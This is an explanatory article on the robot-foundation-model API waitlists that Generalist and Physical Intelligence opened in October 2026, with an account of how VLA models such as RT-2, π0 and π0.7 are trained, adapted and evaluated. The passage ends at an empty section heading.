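# The robotics API waitlists that Generalist and Physical Intelligence opened in October 2026

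## What happened on October 13, 2026, and what is an API for robots?

On October 13, 2026, Generalist and Physical Intelligence, two American startups that build robot foundation models, each opened a waitlist for access to its best models through an API (application programming interface). A robot foundation model is a large neural network that learns from recordings of many robot tasks. Developers can adapt it to a new task or machine with less work than starting from scratch. An API lets a customer's software send requests over a network to a provider's computers and get results back, which is how most apps with a built-in chatbot work.

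Developers could join a waitlist that day, but joining did not give them a working model. Neither company moved to general availability, when anyone with an account can use a service. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), describes the service as a beta, and the company's home page links to the waitlist. A small number of companies had already used the API by then.

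Generalist has published less about its waitlist. As of early November 2026, the index of posts on its website had no entry for an API or a waitlist, and the top post was still about GEN-1.5, the model it released in August. That summer, Generalist had no public API or developer program, according to API Evangelist, a site that catalogues companies' APIs. There is no public evidence that the two companies planned to use the same date.

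### The two companies

Both companies have roots in the same robotics work at Google. Generalist was founded in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia-Backed Robotics Firm Generalist AI Valued at $2 Billion* (2026). Its chief executive, Pete Florence, was a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind and one of the main developers of PaLM-E and RT-2, two early attempts to connect language models to robots. *Generalist AI融资超13亿，8VC领投* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, names two other founders. Chief scientist Andy Zeng worked at Google DeepMind and then OpenAI. Chief technology officer Andrew Barry spent five years at the robot maker Boston Dynamics, where he worked on robots including the humanoid Atlas and the four-legged Spot.

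Physical Intelligence, based in San Francisco, was also founded in 2024, according to the company profile *Physical Intelligence*. The investment research firm Sacra dates the company's seed round to March of that year, so the team may have formed somewhat earlier. Five of the founders were roboticists who left Google, according to Lee's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (2026). One of them, Karol Hausman, worked on RT-2 and is now chief executive. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) also lists Chelsea Finn of Stanford, Sergey Levine of Berkeley and Lachy Groom, a former executive at the payments company Stripe, as founders.

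Both companies sell models and leave building the robots to others. Physical Intelligence says it wants a model that will "control any robot to do any task". Generalist made a similar case in *Accelerating the next phase of physical AI*, its June 2026 funding announcement, which argued that robots will take many forms and that the vital technology will be the intelligence that works across them. This is ambitious because the model has to work on machines that its makers did not design and may never see. Neither company has a model that can do every task on every robot. Vuong and Springenberg (2025), two researchers at Physical Intelligence, said in their talk *Robotics* that this goal still needed several scientific breakthroughs.

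### How a model folds a towel

Suppose a developer has a two-armed robot fixed to a table, and a crumpled towel lies on the table. Software on the robot sends the model the latest camera images, the current position of every joint and the instruction "fold the towel". The model outputs an action chunk, which is a short sequence of movements. The chunk might mean "left gripper to the near corner, close, lift", but it consists of numbers that the robot's motors can follow. After the robot carries out the chunk, the towel lies differently, so the software sends new images and the model outputs another chunk.

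This cycle repeats many times a minute until the towel is folded or someone stops the robot. The robot needs the repetition because cloth is hard to predict. If a corner slips out of the gripper, the next set of images shows the slip, and the next chunk can send the gripper back for the corner. A conventional factory robot doesn't need this because the factory puts each part in the same place every time, so the arm can repeat one fixed motion. Vuong and Springenberg gave laundry fresh from a dryer as an example of objects that nobody can arrange first.

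Researchers call a model with these inputs and outputs a vision-language-action model, or VLA. It grew out of the vision-language model, which takes text and images and produces a written answer. A vision-language model could tell the developer that the towel's left corner has folded under itself. A VLA also takes in the robot's joint positions, and its output moves the gripper to that corner. (Generalist does not much like the label. It trained GEN-1, the predecessor of GEN-1.5, from scratch, and the title of one of its posts on the subject is "Going Beyond World Models & VLAs". In terms of what goes in and what comes out, though, its models do the same job.)

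### RT-2, the first VLA

Google coined the term VLA for RT-2, which it announced in July 2023. A few months earlier it had built PaLM-E, a vision-language model for robotics that could write commands such as "move the blue block to the left". A second, smaller model on the robot had to turn each command into motion. According to Lee, the RT-2 team planned to remove the smaller model and train PaLM-E to control the robot directly.

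The method was similar to prompting an ordinary chatbot. Google's software sent RT-2 a camera image and asked what the robot should do to carry out an instruction. RT-2 returned a string such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". Seven of those eight numbers describe the arm's next movement: three give the gripper's position, three its rotation, and the last how far to open or close it. After the arm moved a few inches, the software sent a new image with the same question and RT-2 returned a new string, a cycle that could repeat dozens of times for a simple task.

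Newer models output more movement at a time. The technology site tbreak reports that GEN-1.5 produces trajectories at 100 steps per second. At that rate, a half-second chunk would hold 50 steps, compared with one in each of RT-2's strings. Folding a towel depends on this speed more than pushing a can does, because the cloth keeps moving as the arms move.

RT-2 excited its team because it could do so much that the robot data had never covered. In one test, the researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter with framed photos of three celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift, which it did. Hausman later pointed out that Swift appeared nowhere in the robot data, so the model must have learned to link her name and face from internet material in its earlier training, then connected that link to the right motion. RT-2 had billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in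 a neural network), while Google's previous robot model, RT-1, had 35 million. Lee compares RT-2's importance to that of GPT-3, the 2020 language model that could do many tasks without specific training for each.

The comparison fits RT-2's understanding better than its dexterity. Picking up a can and setting it down elsewhere is about the easiest task for a robot arm. Vuong and Springenberg say dexterous models that can control several kinds of robot arrived in the second half of 2024, more than a year after RT-2.

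### Where the skill comes from

Text and pictures from the web can teach a model what a towel looks like, but they contain very little about how to pull one flat with two grippers. Developers teach that with demonstrations, which are recordings of the sensor data and movements as someone does the task. They usually record demonstrations through teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely. At Physical Intelligence, operators move a pair of "leader" arms attached to their own arms, and software transfers the motion to the robot's grippers. When an operator folds a towel this way, the recording pairs the camera images at each moment with the arms' movements, and a VLA has to learn how the two are related.

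Collecting this data is slow. For RT-2, Google built three test kitchens and bought 13 robots. Over 17 months, its workers teleoperated the robots through more than 130,000 tasks, such as opening a drawer or putting an object into it, or roughly 20 recordings per robot per day. When Physical Intelligence started, the largest public robot dataset held about 3,800 hours, most of it from static laboratory scenes. After six months of collection, the company had about 10,000 hours of successful recordings. Developers of language models didn't have this problem because the web already held their training data. Springenberg called the search for an equivalent source for robots a major open research question.

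Companies therefore train their models in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns from large and varied data, which might include examples with shirts, drawers and grocery bags from many rooms. In the second, called fine-tuning, the model trains further on data from one task or one robot. For the towel, the developer would record some folds on their own robot and fine-tune the pretrained model on those recordings. The model has already learned a good deal about cloth and grippers, so it should need far fewer recordings than a model that starts from scratch.

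When Physical Intelligence introduced its first model, π0 (pronounced "pi-zero"), in October 2024, it argued that broadly trained robot models could overtake specialized ones at their own tasks, as broadly trained language models had. The analogy is reasonable, but it assumes that training on broad data works as well for movement as it did for text. There is much less robot data than text, so only tests on actual robots can show how far that assumption holds.

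Another difficulty is that robots have different bodies, or embodiments, which include their arms, grippers, cameras and controls. Even two robots with two arms each can differ in reach, number of joints and camera placement. The numbers that put one robot's gripper on the corner of the towel could put another's a hand's width to the side. Physical Intelligence reported some progress on this with π0.7, its model from April 2026. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, the model folded clothing on two industrial UR5e arms, although all its folding demonstrations came from much smaller, hobby-grade hardware. But it had already trained on the industrial arms for other tasks, so the result only shows a skill transferring between robots in its training data. A customer's robot may well be outside that data.

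### Why a robot API has to include some way of teaching the model

A chatbot API can be very simple because all its customers send text and get text back. The provider can serve a law firm and a travel agency with the same unchanged model. Physical Intelligence (2026) contrasted this with robotics in a February post, eight months before its own API. It wrote that a developer with an idea for a language app can just call an existing model, but "Robotics is not like this, yet."

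Customers of a robotics API have different robots. One has the two-armed robot and the towel. Another, in a project that Physical Intelligence showed in its October announcement, has a wheel loader that scoops material into a dump truck in Utah. The images come from different cameras at different heights, and the outputs have to control different machinery. An unchanged model might behave sensibly on a robot that closely resembles those in its training data, but a provider cannot count on customers owning such robots. So access usually comes with a way to adapt the model. Physical Intelligence lets customers upload demonstrations and fine-tune the model. Generalist emphasizes what it calls physical prompting, in which the model receives a demonstration as part of its input and its weights don't change.

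Adaptation also usually takes several rounds. Physical Intelligence found that its partners had different problems, such as an inside-out garment or an ingredient that fell out of a scoop, but that the remedy was much the same: collect demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot, and use the failures to choose what to record next. In the towel example, a first version might handle flat towels but fail on bunched-up ones, so the developer would record more demonstrations with bunched-up towels. Each round requires a person, a robot and towels, whereas a chatbot developer can do something similar in minutes by rewriting a prompt, without any hardware.

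### Who could use robot models before the waitlists

Google never released RT-2. The model was too large to run on a robot, so Google ran it in one of its data centers and sent the commands over the network. Other companies copied the approach, but they had to build their own models.

On February 4, 2025, Physical Intelligence published the weights and code of π0. The weights are the parameter values that training produces, and a model has open weights if anyone may download and run them. The company has since added π0.5, the successor it introduced that April, to the same public code repository. A developer with the towel robot could have started from either model without joining a waitlist or asking permission, but would have needed suitable computers, a way to process the recordings and someone who knew how to train a neural network. Physical Intelligence now says these requirements are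 the main reason for its API.

Physical Intelligence also worked with some companies directly. Vuong and Springenberg described a partner's robot, far from their office, that used a Physical Intelligence model to make a cup of coffee, though nobody from the team had ever had physical access to it. They gave no success rate. The arrangement took a fair amount of effort. Physical Intelligence sent the partner a copy of the model, and engineers from both companies worked through the technical details together.

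On September 25, 2025, Google limited Gemini Robotics 1.5, the VLA that controls a robot's movements, to select partners (Google DeepMind, 2025). The same day, it opened a companion model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, to developers through its ordinary API. This embodied reasoning model can look at the table and plan the steps of folding the towel, but it leaves the movement to another system. It was the first Gemini Robotics model that Google made broadly available (Byrne and Xia, *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*, 2025). Google kept a waitlist for the models that control movement. The waitlist had been running for more than a year by October 2026, and the page for a later version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, still invites testers to join it.

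Before October 13, 2026, a developer with no special relationship to any of the three companies could download an older Physical Intelligence model or wait for access from Google. Through the new waitlists, that developer could apply for access to the two startups' latest models. Physical Intelligence would also supply the computers for fine-tuning and run the finished model on its own servers.

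## What would a developer get from each API?

Physical Intelligence has published enough about its service, the Pi API, to show how a developer would use it. Generalist's API is much harder to describe because no announcement, documentation or price list has turned up in public, though the company may have told applicants more.

### The Pi API, step by step

Physical Intelligence describes a process that developers repeat. They upload data from their own robot, typically demonstrations of the task, and fine-tune a model on computers that the company manages. They then connect the robot to the fine-tuned model through a "hosted gateway", an address on the company's servers that receives the robot's sensor data and returns movements for it to make. After testing the robot, they upload new demonstrations that cover its failures and fine-tune again.

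Uploading data requires a lot of work from the developer. Teleoperation only works if the robot can physically do the task when a person controls it. If its grippers can't hold a small part with a skilled operator controlling them, fine-tuning won't fix that. The developer also has to find the operator and set aside the robot for recording. Physical Intelligence doesn't say how many demonstrations a typical task needs.

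In February, Physical Intelligence said developers had to build controllers, data pipelines and trained models before they could start on the robot application itself. Its API takes over the training and much of the data handling. Developers probably still have to build the controllers, which turn a requested movement into motor signals, because these depend on the machine.

The API probably saves developers the most work on training, because few people know how to do it well. Li (2026), a journalist writing for the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, guessed in *具身智能，也到了 API 时刻？* that perhaps a thousand people in China can really use the tools for training open models.

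It is less clear which model the developer gets, because Physical Intelligence promises its "latest models" without a version number. The newest model named on its home page in late October was π0.7, from April, but the API could be running something newer. The company also says that the latest model in the API is more capable and needs less data for fine-tuning, but it gives no numbers for either claim and doesn't say which older model it is comparing against.

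Physical Intelligence plans to keep replacing the models behind the API with improved ones. This is good news for most developers, since a better base model should need fewer demonstrations to learn the next task. It could be a problem for a factory that has spent three weeks testing a robot and wants its behavior to stay the same. Providers of chatbot APIs often let customers stay on a fixed version of a model for this reason. It is unclear whether Pi API customers will be able to do so, or whether developers would have to fine-tune again after each change of base model.

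Once the robot is working, it depends on a network connection. Most of the applications that Physical Intelligence showed in October ran on its servers, with robots as far away as Japan and Switzerland, and some users had connection problems. The other applications presumably ran some other way, perhaps on a computer on site. But the published workflow offers only hosting, and the company has not said publicly whether customers can download a model after fine-tuning it. A developer who starts from π0.5 instead can keep the finished model on their own machine indefinitely.

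### Choosing what to record next

The last step of the loop, using failures to choose new data, may be the hardest for a newcomer. Li argues that developers need more help than being told to collect more data. They have to work out which part of the task went wrong, what kind of demonstration would fix it, and how to test whether it did. In one of Li's examples, a robot puts eggs into a tray. It may be able to grasp and place an egg, but if the egg slips or the arm knocks the tray sideways, the original demonstrations may not have shown how to recover. Twenty more recordings of perfect placement would not help much, so the developer might do better to start a recording with the tray already crooked.

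Li's article sets a sensible standard for a good API, but it also praises Dexmal, a Chinese company with a rival service, very warmly, and the standard fits Dexmal's product. Dexmal gives customers a guide to data collection and lets them train on records of failed attempts and on corrections that a person makes while the robot is running. Physical Intelligence has done similar research. Its home page describes π\*0.6, a model from November 2025, as one that learns from experience through reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through the results of its own attempts. But the workflow it published for the API mentions only uploading data and fine-tuning on it, so customers may not get every method that the company uses in its own laboratory.

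### Four days at Almond

The most detailed example of an outside team using the API comes from Almond, which builds a two-armed robot called Axol for developers of physical AI. Almond wants Axol to build itself. In Physical Intelligence's video, which plays at normal speed, Axol deburrs spacers for its own assembly. Spacers are small parts that hold two others a fixed distance apart, and deburring removes the rough edges left by cutting or machining. The robot is running a model that Almond's team arrived at after four days of iterating with the API.

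For example, if Axol kept missing one edge, Almond would have concentrated its next recordings on that edge. "Iteration" implies at least two rounds, so if the four days covered the whole effort, each round of recording, training and testing took two days or less on average. That is quick for a team that didn't have to own training computers, and it is probably the best argument for the service so far.

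It is also a single case, and the company that sells the service chose it. Physical Intelligence did not publish how many demonstrations Almond recorded, how many spacers Axol finished or how many a person had to redo. Almond was also unusually well prepared, because it designed the robot and its own customers are AI developers. A business without that experience, such as a bakery renting an arm, would probably need more than four days.

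The task also suits a first project. Spacers of one type are all supposed to have the same shape, unlike towels, and if Axol ruins one, Almond loses a cheap part that no customer is waiting for. Deburring spacers is a very small share of the work of assembling a robot, so Axol is still a long way from building itself.

### Partners that had help, and companies that used the API on their own

Before opening the beta, Physical Intelligence looked at two groups of companies to find out whether its models could work across many industries and machines, and whether developers could improve them without its help. The difference between the groups matters to anyone thinking of applying, because the most impressive example comes from the group that had Physical Intelligence's help.

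The example is a wheel loader in Utah that belongs to Actor, a company that automates heavy machinery. It works at a commercial site with no operator inside, though someone may be watching or steering it from elsewhere, and the video runs at double speed. Actor is one of six partners that Physical Intelligence worked with closely to build a system for each partner's application. The others are AgRobotics, CloudChef, Ultra, Weave and an unnamed dairy company. The wheel loader is good evidence that the models can be adapted to a machine that looks nothing like a pair of arms on a table, but weaker evidence that a developer without such close support could get the same result with an excavator by uploading recordings.

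Almond belongs to the second group, which got early access to the API so that Physical Intelligence could see whether companies would make progress on their own. The group has 14 named companies, among them Chef Robotics, which makes meal-assembly robots, and Formic, which leases robots to factories. The list also has an entry for a hackathon under Actor's logo. Ultra is in both groups, so at least one of the 14 already knew the models well from working with their makers.

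Physical Intelligence wrote that it was impressed by how quickly these companies got started and began to make progress. It published no figures for the whole group, such as how many companies reached a model they would leave running overnight. It also didn't say how much its engineers helped when something went wrong. Early users of a new service tend to get a lot of attention, and customers far down the waitlist will probably get less.

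### What is known about Generalist's API

When Generalist introduced GEN-1 in April, it gave early access to selected partners, as Robotics & Automation News (2026) reported, and acknowledged that not every task had reached the performance needed for production work. Since October, any developer has been able to request access through the waitlist. There is no public information on how many developers Generalist has admitted or how it chooses them.

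It is also unclear which model the API would offer. GEN-1.5, from August, was the newest model the company had presented, but no public document connects it to the API by name. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, the post that introduced it, is about research and never mentions an API. It describes teaching the model a task either by physical prompting, with a single demonstration, or by a very short fine-tuning run on about five minutes of demonstrations. A customer might get either method, or both.

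Customers would get rather different products from the two APIs. Prompting requires no training run. Generalist's researchers picked a recording on a drag-and-drop screen, and the robot started the task immediately. They could make some of these recordings with a pair of handheld grippers and no robot. If the API accepted such recordings, a developer could skip the teleoperation that makes the first step of the Pi API so demanding. Prompting would also be simpler for Generalist to provide, since every customer could share the same unchanged model.

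The drawback is reliability. In the company's tests on ten simple, short tasks, prompting succeeded 59% of the time on average and the short fine-tuning run 83%. A success rate of 59% might be enough for someone trying a robot on a dozen small jobs in an afternoon. On a packing line, even 83% would mean that a person has to step in about once every six attempts. Generalist AI reports that its older GEN-1 succeeded at least 99% of the time on some tasks after additional training, so a manufacturer would want to know whether the API includes fine-tuning and allows longer runs than the one in this test.

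### The two offers side by side

In this table, "not found" means that no public statement on the point has turned up. The companies may have told applicants privately.

| | Physical Intelligence | Generalist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | "Latest models", with no version number | Not found |
| Way of adapting it | Fine-tuning on data that the customer uploads | Not found |
| Data the customer must bring | Recordings from the customer's own robot; amount not found | Not found |
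| Supported hardware | No list found; early users had many kinds of machine | Not found |
| Where inference runs | On the company's servers, through a hosted gateway | Not found |
| Price | No standard price published | Not found |
| Use of customers' data | Not found | Not found |
| Safety terms | Not found | Not found |
| Admission | Waitlist; criteria not found | Waitlist; criteria not found |

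A developer's hardware may affect their chance of getting into Physical Intelligence's beta. The company invites developers with all sorts of robots to apply, but places are limited, and it could give them to developers whose robots it already knows its models can handle. A developer with an unusual robot can't tell from the public material whether to expect a place. Neither company has published a general release date or the number of developers it has admitted.

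### Price

Physical Intelligence opened the beta without a standard price per robot or a uniform contract, according to *Physical Intelligence*, Sacra's profile of the company. Sacra also cites a report that the company had earned no revenue as of October 2026. If that is right, early users were not paying for the service, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of what they would pay.

Sacra expects that a paid version could charge for both adapting the model and running it. The charge for running it could easily become the larger one, because a robot needs new movements for as long as it works, while a person using a chatbot sends only a few questions at a time. If each action chunk covers half a second, the robot needs 7,200 chunks an hour, or 57,600 in an eight-hour shift. A fee of a hundredth of a cent per chunk would come to $5.76 per shift, and a fee of a tenth of a cent to $57.60. The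 lower fee would be small compared with almost any wage, but the higher one would substantially reduce the customer's savings, even before counting the cost of the robot and of the person who helps it when it gets stuck.

Charging by the hour would make the cost easier to predict. Li reports that Dream Labs, which launched a robot API the same month, bills for the time the robot spends working. Physical Intelligence could do the same, but a developer writing a business plan today would have to guess both the billing method and the price.

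### Customers' data and safety

A demonstration can reveal a lot about the business that recorded it. The camera images may show a factory's layout, an unreleased product or workers' faces, and the movements contain the skill itself. If Chef Robotics recorded a clever way to scoop sticky rice and the recording went into the training data for the next general model, its competitors could rent the same skill a few months later.

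Physical Intelligence says it learns how to improve its models from the ways people use them, because real applications show what the models can and cannot do. This could mean that its staff study the failures and then collect their own data, or that they train new models on what customers upload. The difference matters a great deal to customers. Sacra points out that releasing open models doesn't automatically give the company rights to customers' training data, so whether it trains on uploads will depend on the contract. A careful applicant would ask for a written answer before uploading anything, and would also ask whether the company deletes the recordings when a customer leaves.

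The missing safety terms matter more for more dangerous robots. If Axol makes a wrong movement, Almond loses a spacer or perhaps a gripper, but a wrong movement by a wheel loader could kill somebody. In an ordinary industrial accident, investigators can look at the robot's maker, the company that installed it and the employer. With hosted inference, they can also look at the company whose server generated the movement and at the customer's own demonstrations, which helped to shape it. Sacra lists accidents among the main business risks for Physical Intelligence because they could lead to legal claims and closer attention from regulators.

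Useful terms would state which applications the company forbids, who pays for damage, and what the robot should do if the connection drops during a movement. Until such terms are public, developers have to assume that they are responsible for the emergency stop, the speed limits and the fence around the robot.

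## How do Physical Intelligence's models learn a task?

The main models in Physical Intelligence's π series all have the same two parts. The larger part is a vision-language model already trained on images and text from the web. The smaller part, which the company calls the action expert, produces the robot's movements. Customers who fine-tune a model through the Pi API are probably training some version of this pair, though the company hasn't described the process in that much detail.

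*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design. It adds an action expert with about 300 million parameters to PaliGemma, an open vision-language model from Google with 3 billion. PaliGemma's weights process the camera images and the instruction, while the action expert's weights process the robot's joint positions and the unfinished movements. The action expert can use everything PaliGemma has computed about the scene, but no information flows the other way, which keeps PaliGemma's input close to that of its original training.

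This split also saves time, because PaliGemma processes the images only once while the action expert runs ten times to produce one action chunk. On a consumer graphics card, the whole computation took 73 milliseconds, including 27 for the ten runs.

Unlike RT-2, π0 outputs the actions for 50 time steps at once, as continuous values rather than whole numbers. A two-armed robot like the one with the towel needs 14 values per step, for six joints and a gripper on each arm. The largest robot in the data needs 18, so π0 always uses 18 values per step and pads the data from robots that need fewer with zeros. A chunk therefore contains 900 numbers. On a robot that takes 50 steps per second, a chunk lasts one second, but the robot carries out only the first half before π0 generates a new one.

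### Flow matching

Suppose half the operators who recorded towel folding reached for the left corner first and half for the right. A network trained to output the single movement with the smallest average squared error will average the two and send the gripper to the middle of the towel, which no operator did. Flow matching, a relative of the diffusion method behind many image generators, avoids this. The network starts from random noise and turns it, step by step, into one plausible movement.

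In training, the software takes a real action chunk A from a recording, a block of random noise ε of the same size, and a number τ between 0 and 1. It mixes them:

A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded movement. The network receives the mixture, the value of τ and the observation o (the images, the instruction and the joint positions). Its task is to output the direction from the noise to the action, u = A − ε. Leaving out the subscripts for the robot's own time steps, the loss is

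L^τ(θ) = E ‖v_θ(A^τ, o) − u(A^τ | A)‖²

Here v_θ is the network's output, θ stands for its weights, and E means the average over recordings and random noise. The double bars with the small 2 mean the sum of squared differences over all the numbers in the chunk. Each gradient step changes the weights slightly to reduce this loss.

As an example of one step for a single number in the chunk, suppose for now that every operator went to the right corner, so A = 1. If the noise is −0.6 and τ is 0.25, the mixture is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−0.6) = −0.2, and the correct direction is 1 − (−0.6) = 1.6. If the network outputs 1.3, the squared error is 0.09.

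When the robot is working there is no recording to compare with. The software draws fresh noise and follows the network's directions in small steps of size δ:

A^(τ+δ) = A^τ + δ · v_θ(A^τ, o)

π0 uses ten steps, so δ = 0.1. From noise of −0.6, a network that outputs 1.6 moves the value to −0.6 + 0.1 × 1.6 = −0.44. Nine more steps with the same output bring it to 1, the right corner.

When the data contain two corners, a perfectly trained network that starts from −0.6 first moves the value toward the middle, because the mixture is still mostly noise and either corner is possible. After four steps the value is about −0.42. As the noise shrinks, a value left of the middle makes the left corner more likely, so the direction reverses and the tenth step ends at −1. A start at +0.6 would have ended at the right corner, so the robot picks one corner or the other, as the operators did.

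(Anyone who checks this against the paper will find a sign error. Black and colleagues print the direction as ε − A, which would carry the value away from the action under their own generation rule. *pi0 / pi0.5 代码阅读笔记*, a set of notes on the company's published code, has A − ε for the paper's convention. The notes also explain that the code runs τ in the opposite direction, with noise at 1, and there ε − A is correct.)

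Black and colleagues also chose small values of τ more often in training, so most of the mixtures were very noisy. They reasoned that a camera image narrows down the right movement far more than a caption narrows down a picture. The hard part is therefore working out the rough movement from the scene, which the network has to do when the mixture is very noisy.

### Broad data first, then careful data

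π0's own training data came from seven robot configurations and 68 tasks. Public datasets made up another 9.1% of the mixture. Laundry folding had so many recordings that it could have crowded out easier tasks, so the team weighted each combination of task and robot by n^0.43, where n is its number of samples. With this weighting, a combination with 100 times as many samples counts only about seven times as much.

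For fine-tuning, the team used cleaner recordings of operators doing the task fluently and consistently. A model trained only on these recordings would be brittle, because they contain few mistakes and so few examples of recovering from them. The broader data has plenty of recoveries but also a lot of clumsy work. Black and colleagues argue that a model needs both kinds of data.

The simplest tasks needed about 5 hours of fine-tuning data, and the most complex needed 100 hours or more. These figures can help a customer estimate how much data to record, but they are two years old, and Physical Intelligence says its latest model needs less.

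π0 could fold a T-shirt almost every time straight after pretraining, as long as the shirt started flat on the table. Harder jobs, such as taking crumpled laundry out of a bin or packing eggs, needed fine-tuning. Across seven of these jobs, with ten trials each, the fine-tuned model earned more than half of the available points on every one. That was impressive in 2024, but half the points on an egg-packing task can mean a half-filled carton. Black and colleagues acknowledged that some tasks didn't work reliably, and that they couldn't predict how much data a task would need to become nearly perfect.

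### From π0 to π0.7

The models between π0 and π0.7 are now mostly of historical interest, but π0.7 uses something from several of them. π0.5, from April 2025, could control a mobile robot that cleaned up a kitchen or bedroom it had never been in. It also worked with short descriptions of the next step, such as "open the fridge door", alongside the overall task.

π\*0.6 followed in November 2025. A model that only copies demonstrations has little chance to become faster or steadier than the operators. With a method called RECAP, Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning to train on the robot's own successes and failures and on corrections from people. This produced specialists, each fine-tuned for one job such as making espresso or building boxes.

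In March 2026, the company added a memory system called MEM and a method called the RL Token, according to its home page, *Physical Intelligence*. MEM is for tasks that last more than ten minutes. For example, a robot that has to put exactly two scoops of coffee beans into a grinder needs memory because the current camera image may not show whether it has already added one. The company extracts the RL Token from a VLA so that a robot can improve quickly through reinforcement learning while it practices. The company reports that robots work faster on precise tasks after a few hours of data.

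### What is new in π0.7

π0.7 came out on April 16, 2026, and is the newest model that Physical Intelligence has described in detail. The company has not named it, or any other version, as the model behind the Pi API, but π0.7 is still the best available guide to what a customer might be fine-tuning.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with about 5 billion parameters. Its vision-language part comes from Google's Gemma 3, and its action expert has grown to 860 million parameters. The action expert still learns by flow matching, but its errors no longer change the weights of the vision-language part. That part learns from movements written as discrete tokens, which is closer to how RT-2 worked. The company introduced this separation in 2025 to help its models keep what they had learned from the web.

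The bigger change is in the training data. Ai and colleagues kept many of the bad recordings that robotics teams usually filter out, including failed demonstrations and recordings of robots running earlier models, some from the RECAP training. They also added first-person videos of people doing tasks, public robot datasets, and web data such as questions about images.

A model trained on all this without labels tends to blend good and bad ways of doing the task, so the team labeled the recordings. A label gives the length of the episode, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in the labeled segment. People scored the quality and marked the mistakes. One example in the paper reads "Task: peel vegetables. Subtask: pick up the peeler. Speed: 8000. Quality: 5. Mistake: false." The speed is the episode's length in time steps, so 8,000 means 160 seconds on a robot that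 runs at 50 steps per second.

The labels let the model learn what slow and clumsy work looks like from recordings of it. When the robot is working, the software always sets the labels to quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed faster than about 85% of the recordings of that task. It can also run the model with and without the labels and exaggerate the difference between the two results to push the movement further toward what the labels describe.

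#### Subgoal images

An instruction such as "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the gripper should hold the handle, so π0.7 can also take subgoal images, which show what each camera should see a few seconds later. A separate model generates them from the current camera images and the description of the next step. Ai and colleagues built this "world model" from BAGEL, an open image generator with 14 billion parameters. It generates a new set of images every four seconds or whenever the next step changes.

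A subgoal image makes the action expert's task easier, because it only has to find the movement that leads from one picture to another. The image generator's training data also covers far more of the world than any robot's data does, so it can often draw a reasonable result for an object that is missing from the robot data. But generating the images takes a lot of computing. Each set takes 1.25 seconds on four of Nvidia's H100 data-center chips, in addition to the one that runs π0.7. The robot keeps moving while the images are generated.

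In training, the team added subgoal images to only a quarter of the examples and randomly left out other parts of the prompt. The model can therefore work with whichever parts of the prompt it gets, including just a plain instruction.

### Does one general model match the specialists?

Ai and colleagues first tested π0.7 on jobs that were in its training data, without fine-tuning it for each one. Its success rates were about the same as those of the π\*0.6 specialists on espresso, box building and two kinds of laundry. It also completed more successful attempts per hour on box building and on the harder laundry test, which involved a button-up shirt. On other jobs, such as peeling vegetables and replacing a trash bag, it came close to versions of π0.6 that the company had fine-tuned for each job.

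This is useful because a single model is much easier to maintain than a dozen specialists. But π0.7 had trained on recordings from the π\*0.6 specialists, so somebody still had to train a specialist for each job with reinforcement learning first. A customer with a new task would have no specialist for the model to copy.

The team also trained versions of π0.7 without the labels or without the recordings of earlier models at work. Both did worse on all four jobs, especially in successes per hour. A cleaner test of the labels used only laundry data. The team sorted the recordings by quality and speed, then trained eight new models on the best 30%, 50% or 80% of them or on the full set, with and without labels. Adding the worse recordings kept improving the results with labels, but could make the model worse without them. This is encouraging for customers with mediocre demonstrations, if the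 Pi API lets them add such labels. The company doesn't mention labels in the workflow it has published.

The team separately tested whether robots follow instructions, because labels don't guarantee that they will. It gave robots 14 sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. π0.7 followed clearly more of the instructions than π0.5 and π0.6 did.

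In another test, researchers told the robot to put the dishes in the trash and the trash in the dish bin. Every recording of this task in the training data showed the opposite, so a model that ignored the instruction and repeated what it was trained on would have failed. π0.7 did much better than the older models. It needed the subgoal images to succeed at moving food from the microwave to the fridge, which was also the reverse of its training data.

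### Folding a shirt with unfamiliar arms

π0.7 folded shirts on two industrial UR5e arms, though it had learned the skill only from recordings of smaller, lighter arms. The UR5e arms are heavy, their grippers are fairly imprecise, and they stand at the sides of the table, so copying the small robot's motion wouldn't work. Operators of the small robot often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the UR5e, π0.7 brought the gripper straight down, which suits those arms better.

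For comparison, the company recruited ten of its most experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of teleoperation. They knew the small robot well but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. Each had three tries and no practice beforehand.

| | Task progress | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operators, 30 trials | 90.9% | 80.6% |
| π0.7 with subgoal images | 85.6% | 80% |

Task progress was the average share of points earned, so a half-folded shirt still earned partial credit. Success required all six points, three for the folds and three for the quality of the result.

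The robot's and operators' success rates are strikingly close, but they are less exact than they look. Ai and colleagues don't give the number of robot trials. If there were 30, as there were for the operators, a measured rate of 80% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 63% to 90%. The operators' figure of 80.6% is also slightly puzzling, because no whole number of successes out of 30 gives that rate. The team may have averaged or counted in a way the paper doesn't describe, but this makes little difference to the comparison.

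The people in the comparison were also on their first few tries. An operator who spent a week with the UR5e arms would surely do better, while π0.7 would stay at 80% without further training. And every shirt started flat on the table, which made it much easier to fold than a crumpled one from a dryer.

Even with those limits, this is good evidence that a skill can transfer between quite different robots. A company could save a lot of work by recording demonstrations on cheap, light arms and then using the skill on heavy ones. Simpler jobs transferred more easily, and the older models could transfer some of them too. π0.6 did well at putting a bag into a backpack on a small robot, even though all the recordings came from the UR5e pair. The gap between the models grew when the robots were very different. π0.7 did much better than either older model when a single UR5e arm had to put shirts into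 a grocery bag, a job recorded with two small arms.

### The air fryer

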